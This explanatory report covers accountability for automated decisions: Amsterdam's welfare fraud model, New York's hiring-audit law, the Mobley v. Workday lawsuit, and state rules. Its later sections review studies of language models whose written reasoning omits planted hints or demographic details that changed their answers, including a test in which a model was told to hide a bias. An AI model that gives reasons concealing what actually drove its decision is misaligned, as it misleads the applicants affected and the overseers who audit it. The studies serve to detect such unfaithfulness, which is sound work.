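Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives the results by nationality.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
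|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | **13.7%** | **17.7%** |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

Dutch applicants fare better on the first three measures, and non-Dutch applicants on the last. The city adopted the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to face a needless investigation, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western nationality.

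To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. But the gap in the last measure grew, and so did the model's bias against parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often.

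#### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was probably too low. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 12 per cent of 800 men and 14.6 per cent of 800 women, for example, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

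The pilot's manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

Smart Check was much easier to examine than SyRI because its model was interpretable. The city gave journalists the model, so they could score an imaginary applicant and see which features counted against her. They needed the pilot's outcomes to learn how the model treated women, and the city calculated these for them because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. An applicant who understood her score would still have had trouble contesting it, because the model was trained on investigators' opinions about which cases deserved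 attention, and the city admitted that these were subjective.

Public records can also be misleading. In September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, the register listed Smart Check as out of use but still described it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI but applied it to a bad idea. He objected to judging people by what others had done in the past, and suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was uneasy that the city went back to its caseworkers, because its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions, but has postponed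 it several times.

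## Hiring software in the United States and the law of bias audits

New York City law requires employers to have some hiring software tested for bias every year and to publish the results, whereas Amsterdam tested its welfare model voluntarily. The New York test compares outcomes across groups, as ProPublica's audit of COMPAS did, but doesn't explain individual decisions.

The case for auditing outcomes is stronger in hiring than in lending. A bank can approve everyone who qualifies, but an employer with one vacancy can hire only one applicant, so someone may be rejected because of another person's application. An auditor can compare the results of all the applications, including those a rejected applicant can't see.

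Hiring software can select applicants from every group at equal rates and still make many mistakes. Suppose a job requires 12 months of relevant experience, and the software misreads a man's CV and records 4 months instead of 14. An audit by sex and ethnicity won't find the error unless such errors affect one group more than another. Software that picked applicants at random would probably pass too, because it would select a similar share of every large group.

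### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring and promotion. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, software meets this description only if the employer does one of the following:

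- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a different conclusion reached by people or from other evidence

If recruiters give a score and an interview equal weight, the law doesn't apply.

An employer that the law covers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the software. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. Each violation can cost the employer up to $1,500 a day.

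Candidates may ask for another selection process, but New York City's rules don't oblige the employer to provide one. DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out" of the software. The research institute Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* more accurately calls it a right to request alternative methods.

### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

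The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The website AI Audits USA defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. If the software selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 24 of 100 from another, the second group's ratio is

(24 / 100) / (40 / 100) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6

When software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

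American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In this example, the software would have to select 32 people from the second group to reach 0.8. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that New York requires employers to report their ratios. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, though it might then face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

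The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that don't appear in the separate figures.

| Selected | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | **20 of 100** | 60 of 200 |
| Black applicants | **20 of 100** | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Total | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

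Here the ratio is 1 for women compared with men and for black applicants compared with white applicants, but white women and black men each have a ratio of 0.5.

The choice of data can also hide differences. Suppose one department selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, while another selects 24 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Each department has a ratio of 0.6, but pooling them gives a ratio of 1. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may leave some past data, such as particular periods, out of an audit if they disclose this. The rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

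Auditors have found faults in the law too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report problems with the quality of the data, the groups the law includes and the ratio. They work for a company that sells audit software, which gives them a commercial interest but also experience of doing the calculations. The law leaves out age and disability, both central to the main American lawsuit over hiring software.

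### What a rejected applicant learns

The man with the misread CV would learn from the notice that the employer used software to assess his experience. He could also look up the ratio for men of his ethnicity. He would not learn from either that the software had recorded his experience as 4 months.

A low ratio wouldn't prove that his rejection was wrong either. In the example with a ratio of 0.6, the software rejected 76 people in the second group. At the first group's selection rate, it would have rejected 60. The audit suggests that 16 more people should have been selected, but it doesn't identify them.

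### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count that found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters gave it too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to the New York State Society of CPAs (NYSSCPA).

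This discretion can also distort the results that employers publish. Suppose 100 employers test their software privately and 40 of them get ratios below 0.8. If those 40 decide that the law doesn't apply to them and the other 60 publish their audits, the public will see only ratios of 0.8 or more. Nearly all the audits found for *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. A law that applied to any software that ranks candidates, whatever weight recruiters gave the ranking, would give employers much less discretion.

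Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that took part in the research, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use even the published audits.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from a technology company. The small number is hard to interpret because applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about, and employers that break the notice rule don't tell them about it.

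In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

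The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. Neither check covered employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and examine audits more closely. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Those refusals weaken the promised improvements, because better complaint handling won't expose an employer that nobody knows to complain about.

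### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but many employers buy their software from the same vendor. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against one such vendor, Workday, concerns whether the company can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring.

Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every one rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another job required the same qualifications as the job he was already doing for that company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability.

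#### Whether a vendor can be liable

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions, much as SCHUFA had argued about its credit scores in Germany. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him submit a new one.

In July 2024, Judge Lin allowed the main part of the case to continue. She explained in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) that federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and that an employer can't avoid liability by handing its hiring to someone else. If employers let Workday's software decide whom to reject, Workday may therefore be liable as their agent. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age, because the employer alone would have chosen the criterion.

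Lin rejected Mobley's other theories, that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate. Mobley's remaining federal claims concern disparate impact. The CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026, but it still applies to employment. To win his age claim, for example, Mobley must show that older applicants did significantly worse, identify the practice responsible, and prove that this practice caused the difference.

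Mobley reached this stage without seeing a score or a formula. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge relied on the number and timing of his rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. These made his claim plausible, which is all the law requires before the two sides exchange evidence.

#### Who may join

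In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which people have to choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020, if:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
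2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. Lin answered that the size of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from learning about the case. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include applicants screened by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had bought.

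The case has since grown. In June 2026 the court let the plaintiffs use California's employment law even for jobs in other states, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the software from its California headquarters, but it dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked for a class action that would also cover race, sex and disability, according to the radio station BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

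#### Where the case stands

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the data exchanged in the case don't include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

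The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who need them to compare older and younger applicants. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating age from graduation dates. Such estimates contain errors, and random errors make the difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose employers select 40 per cent of younger applicants and 24 per cent of older ones, the two groups are equally large, and the estimates misclassify a tenth of each group. The measured rates become 38.4 and 25.6 per cent, and the impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.67.

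Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway. BIN 1230 reports that people sent 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and received 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If a feature cut an older person's chance of an offer from 8 to 4 per cent, she would still receive mostly rejections from both kinds of employer. Her rejections, however many, therefore can't show whether the feature is harmful.

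### What lawsuits and audits can reveal

Workday's own records could provide better evidence. At a hearing, the company acknowledged that it can see which customers have switched on AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also retrieve the results of Candidate Skills Match, which rates how well an applicant fits a job, for example as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". With enough of these records, a statistician could check whether older applicants get "low" more often than younger ones with similar qualifications.

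A New York audit might never collect this evidence. The audit doesn't cover age, and it happens only if an employer accepts that the law applies. A court can order a company to hand over relevant records regardless of the company's view of the law, and can examine one vendor's software across many employers. Since October 2025, California has also required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, so that more of the evidence will survive until a lawsuit.

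But lawsuits are slow. Almost four years after Mobley sued, the public has no figures on how older applicants fare under Workday's software, while an employer that follows Local Law 144 has to publish results every year. Companies can also ask a court to keep their records confidential, and a settlement could end the case before any statistics become public.

Audits and lawsuits could support each other. A published ratio of 0.6 would have given Mobley a better starting point than the time stamp on a rejection email. But the risk of such a lawsuit also gives an employer with a poor ratio a reason to decide that the audit law doesn't apply to it.

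### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado took a different approach in May 2024 with a law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It would have required companies to take steps against discrimination and assess the risks of their systems. After an unfavourable decision, a company would also have had to give the reasons, state how far AI had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. The person could then have corrected wrong data and appealed.

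These rights would have helped the man with the misread CV if the reasons had included the 4 months. The law allowed companies to withhold trade secrets, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

Business groups called the law vague and expensive, especially for small companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that it is not always possible to determine what caused a discriminatory result or who was responsible for it. Consumer groups and trade unions broadly supported the law but wanted independent audits, fewer exemptions and stronger enforcement.

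Governor Jared Polis signed the law expecting the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators considered a bill that would have let people request a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced a decision. It would also have made developers and the companies using their systems jointly liable. The two sides couldn't agree, and the legislature only postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

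The federal government also wanted to stop such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law, on the grounds that its rules on unequal outcomes might force AI models to produce false results. Although an executive order can't repeal a state law, it can make the law expensive to defend. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech.

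Colorado then replaced the law with the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who sent the department a comment on the draft, summarises her objections in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*.

Thornhill argues that telling an applicant the employer considered "employment information" gives him nothing to investigate. If the employer told him it had recorded four months of experience and required twelve, he could dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. She also wants reviewers to have authority to change a decision, and employers to record at the time what the reviewers considered. The department had not adopted her proposals when she published the summary in November.

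### California's rules from January 2027

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education and health care, although the state's privacy law exempts much of the data banks hold. The table compares the rules with New York's law and Colorado's original law.

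| | New York City | Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | no reasons for the individual decision | the reasons, AI's contribution, and the type and source of data | on request, the system's logic, its output and how the business used it |
| Correction | not included | correction of wrong data | correction under the general privacy law |
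| Review | a chance to request another process | an appeal, with human review where feasible | an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions for hiring |

California lets businesses withhold trade secrets from their explanations. Even so, the man with the misread CV would have a good chance of learning how the software assessed his experience, and he could ask the employer to correct its record.

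He might still have no way to get the rejection reversed. A business normally has to let people opt out of the software or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But an employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the software only to judge whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. He could argue that software that misreads CVs doesn't work, but the privacy law doesn't let him sue over this, so he would have to persuade the regulator or the attorney general to act.

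The rules also don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. An earlier draft covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision. Business groups objected to the cost, and the regulator narrowed the rules to software that replaces human decisions or nearly does. Trade unions and privacy groups warned that companies could now avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR also gives companies an incentive to do this.

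California at least defines what that reviewer must do. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An applicant who applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour would have good reason to ask whether anyone had analysed the output.

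## Language models that write their own reasons

A credit score comes without reasons, so lenders use tools such as LIME and SHAP to work them out afterwards. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can write its own reasons. An employer can give it a CV and get back a recommendation to reject the applicant, a paragraph of reasons, and answers to any further questions. But the model generates the reasons as it does any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that they describe what led to the recommendation.

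*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how understandable and convincing readers find it. A language model's explanations are usually plausible, but unlike the rules MYCIN printed, they may not be faithful, so researchers have to test them.

### Where organisations use them

The clearest evidence of use comes from hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, report that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have deployed such systems. According to O'Bannon (2026), in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, most employers use some kind of AI in recruitment, though the 87 per cent figure doesn't separate language models from older software. But in a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting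 back at employer plans to use AI*, 64 per cent of British people rejected the use of AI to filter job applications.

Evidence from lending, insurance and government is thinner. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the sectors adopting agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using other software. Only 2 per cent of enterprises had deployed agents at scale by early 2025, and 15 per cent had systems for explaining AI. These figures don't show how many agents decide loans or claims and how many only answer customers' questions.

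### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an expert, and checked whether it appeared in the reasoning. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these biases systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

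Researchers at Anthropic extended the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it.

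Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Young kept the 10,276 cases with text hints in which the model had switched to that wrong answer.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint.

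By this measure, the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the looser method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | **36%** | 69% |
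| A Stanford professor favours this answer | **54%** | **97%** |
| An answer key in the question's data | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79% | 88% |
| All five | 70% | 83% |

The professor's row shows how much the result depends on the definition of disclosure. A model can mention the professor in its reasoning and then justify the same answer on other grounds. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the full range of results. Even a bare mention is useful to someone contesting a decision, because she then knows what to ask about.

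Results from different studies are also hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 75 per cent of the time in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but they may have left it out because the prompt asked them to select one answer and their replies were short. Either way, a rejected applicant who receives only the final text would see much less than the company could find in its own records.

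### Explanations that help predict a model

Tests with planted hints become less informative as models get better at ignoring hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models descriptions of people, such as patients or employees, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer about a person who differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

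(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that an outside observer lacks.

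However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

People seem to benefit from such explanations too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations made both human and machine predictions more accurate, though the gain depended strongly on how the test cases were built.

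Counterfactual explanations, in which a model names an edit to the input that would change its answer, are easier to check because anyone with access to the model can test the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much better at naming edits that worked, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Young found almost no relation between size and the disclosure of hints. These results are compatible, because a model can name a change that would reverse its decision and still omit another influence on it.

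The same distinction explains how Mayne and colleagues could be fairly optimistic. An explanation that correctly describes how a model uses income and debt will predict most of its loan decisions, even if it leaves out a smaller effect of the applicant's religion. But an applicant who wanted to challenge her decision as discriminatory would need to know about that effect.

### Résumés and loan applications with one detail changed

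Karvonen and Marks gave several models real résumés and changed only the details that signalled race or sex. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

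The researchers then looked for mentions of race or sex in the reasoning. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they examined 63 résumés on which the decision had changed with the demographic signal, and found none. Attending a historically black college could also shift decisions, so removing names from applications would not solve the problem.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. One model suggests details that might matter and writes two versions of each application, with and without the detail. The model under test decides on both. The method reports a detail if it shifts decisions by more than chance and appears as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Across seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications, the largest effects were:

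| Detail in the application | Change in approval rate, in percentage points | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A woman rather than a man | +2.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Minority religion | +3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| More formal writing | +4.4 | Gemma 3 27B |
| Better English | +4.8 | Gemma 3 27B |
| Minority ethnicity | **+6.0** | Claude Sonnet 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was given one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A refused applicant who read the first explanation would conclude that she had too much debt, and she could check the ratio, find it correct and give up.

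To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain details and hide this in its reasoning. The method detected 85 per cent of these biases. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other researchers are building standard tests of this kind. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) changes only the applicant's name and examines a model's résumé summaries, because a recruiter may read the summary instead of the résumé. *PopResume* (2026) uses 60,800 résumés to separate differences that arise through education and work experience from those that arise through names and addresses. This distinction would help a court because an employer can defend a preference for experience much more easily than one for a postcode.

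### What a missing reason proves

When a factor that affected the decisions rarely appears in the stated reasons, those reasons are incomplete, and a recruiter who read them to check for discrimination would miss the factor. The omission doesn't show that the model hid the factor deliberately or that using it was improper. An employer may have good reason to value formal writing in some jobs.

When a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer, the reasons it does give may still have influenced that answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 such pieces of reasoning. They cut each one off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, pasted each beginning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model reached the answer the hint had suggested,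 and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint influences which facts the model brings up and whether it reconsiders, and the resulting sentences then influence the answer.

They found signs of the same process in hiring. For eight résumés, they compared a small model's reasoning about black women and white men with otherwise identical applications. On average, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions. The sample is tiny, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, but it suggests how a reason can be both genuine and biased. A candidate may be overqualified and be rejected for that reason, yet the model may raise the point less often when the same résumé has a different name.

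Chance also affects the decisions, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose 1,000 loan applications each have two versions, one of which gives the applicant a minority religion. The model approves 60 only in the minority-religion version and 23 only in the other, a difference of 37 approvals, or 3.7 percentage points. If belonging to the minority religion only ever helped, and random changes were equally common in both directions, 37 of the 83 changed decisions would be due to religion and 46 to chance. Even a model that always disclosed the influence of religion would then cite it in only 45 per cent of the 83.

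For the religion effect in Claude Sonnet 4, the actual figure was 12.4 per cent, which is hard to explain this way. But with more random variation, say 100 changes in one direction and 63 in the other, the fully candid model would cite religion in only 23 per cent of changed decisions. A 30 per cent threshold would then wrongly classify it as silent. An individual applicant also could not tell whether religion or chance had decided her case.

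A model that often mentions a trait may still be biased by it. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely ethnicity, sometimes calling it irrelevant, so the method left many of these details off its list of unmentioned biases. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that these details still affected the model's decisions.

### Why LIME and SHAP fit long texts and agents badly

LIME and SHAP can weight the words of a short text without relying on the model's own account, which may be unreliable. But a job application may contain thousands of words, and a single word often means little alone. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment", for example, reverses its meaning. Removing words at random also produces broken sentences unlike anything an applicant would write, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats normal text.

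Agents pose a different problem, since an early mistake becomes the input for later steps. Suppose an agent handles the loan application of the woman whose file contains someone else's late payment:

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches a credit database by name | **two late payments, one belonging to someone else** |
| 2 | runs the bank's formula | 510 points, with 540 needed |
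| 3 | decides | refusal |
| 4 | writes a letter | "Your payment history did not meet our standards" |

SHAP could correctly attribute points to late payments in step 2, and the letter could faithfully describe step 3, without either revealing that the search in step 1 had matched the wrong person. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for explanations of the whole system, including which tools it used and how their output affected what it did next.

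### Finding the faulty step in a record

In *From Features to Actions* (February 2026), Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues compared attribution with examining an agent's trace, the record of its actions, tool calls and results. They first applied attribution to two small programs that sorted job adverts into IT and other work. When they altered the data slightly, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable for the simpler program (correlation 0.86) but less so for the other, a small neural network (0.61).

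The study tested agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-search tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, checked each trace for six kinds of fault without being told whether the agent had succeeded. In the airline tasks, the fault most closely linked to failure was losing track of the situation, for example by acting on outdated information. GPT-5 found it in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Agents with this fault succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for the rest, a difference of 36 percentage points, or the 49 per cent relative reduction that the study highlights.

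These percentages are based on few cases. They correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the study elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With six kinds of fault tested, a difference of this size could still be due to chance. There is even less to compare in the web tasks, where the agent succeeded in only two.

The comparison with attribution is also less direct than it sounds. The researchers used SHAP only to rank GPT-5's six yes-or-no findings by how useful they were for predicting success. The ranking was sensible, but SHAP could not show where a particular run had gone wrong, because the data no longer contained the steps. The argument for traces is still strong, since nobody can locate a mistaken search without a record of it. The experiment adds some evidence that a machine can read such records, but it doesn't establish how often GPT-5 identified the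 right fault.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each run of an agent. It would contain the explanation, the evidence behind it (such as tool inputs and outputs), and checks on its reliability, such as whether the agent does the same thing when rerun. Raza and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, would also include the agent's plans and any changes to its memory. They haven't yet tested the packet in deployed systems or with users.

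### What a model's internal workings can add

Researchers can also look inside a model. As it reads a résumé, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about black and white people, and for texts about men and women. Each difference gives a direction along which the model represents race or sex. They then shifted the activations to the midpoint:

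v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v · u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 8 along the direction and the other averages 2, the formula moves every résumé to 5 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

In the four models whose weights the researchers could edit, this always reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the gap linked to colleges, although the researchers had found the directions in a separate set of artificial texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

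Editing the model's representation of race gives better evidence about the use of race than searching the model's reasoning. An employer could test one rejected application by running the model on it many times with and without the edit. If the acceptance rate changed, the representation had probably affected the result. But Karvonen and Marks measured averages over many résumés and did not test whether the edit is precise enough to settle a single dispute. The method also requires access to the model's activations and covers only the traits someone has thought to look for.

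Other internal methods are further from practical use. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in a model's activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a project that trained separate probes to predict the correct answer to a question and the answer the model would choose, then used the gap between the two predictions to correct the model. A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about an applicant's age, but not that the decision depended on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, for instance by blocking the model's access to parts of the text as it answers. The blocking measure depended partly on how uncertain the answer was, so the researchers preferred one based on small changes to the input.

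None of these methods explains a refusal in a form an applicant could read. For now, they are most useful to an expert who already suspects that a particular trait mattered.

### Records and repeated tests compared with a written account

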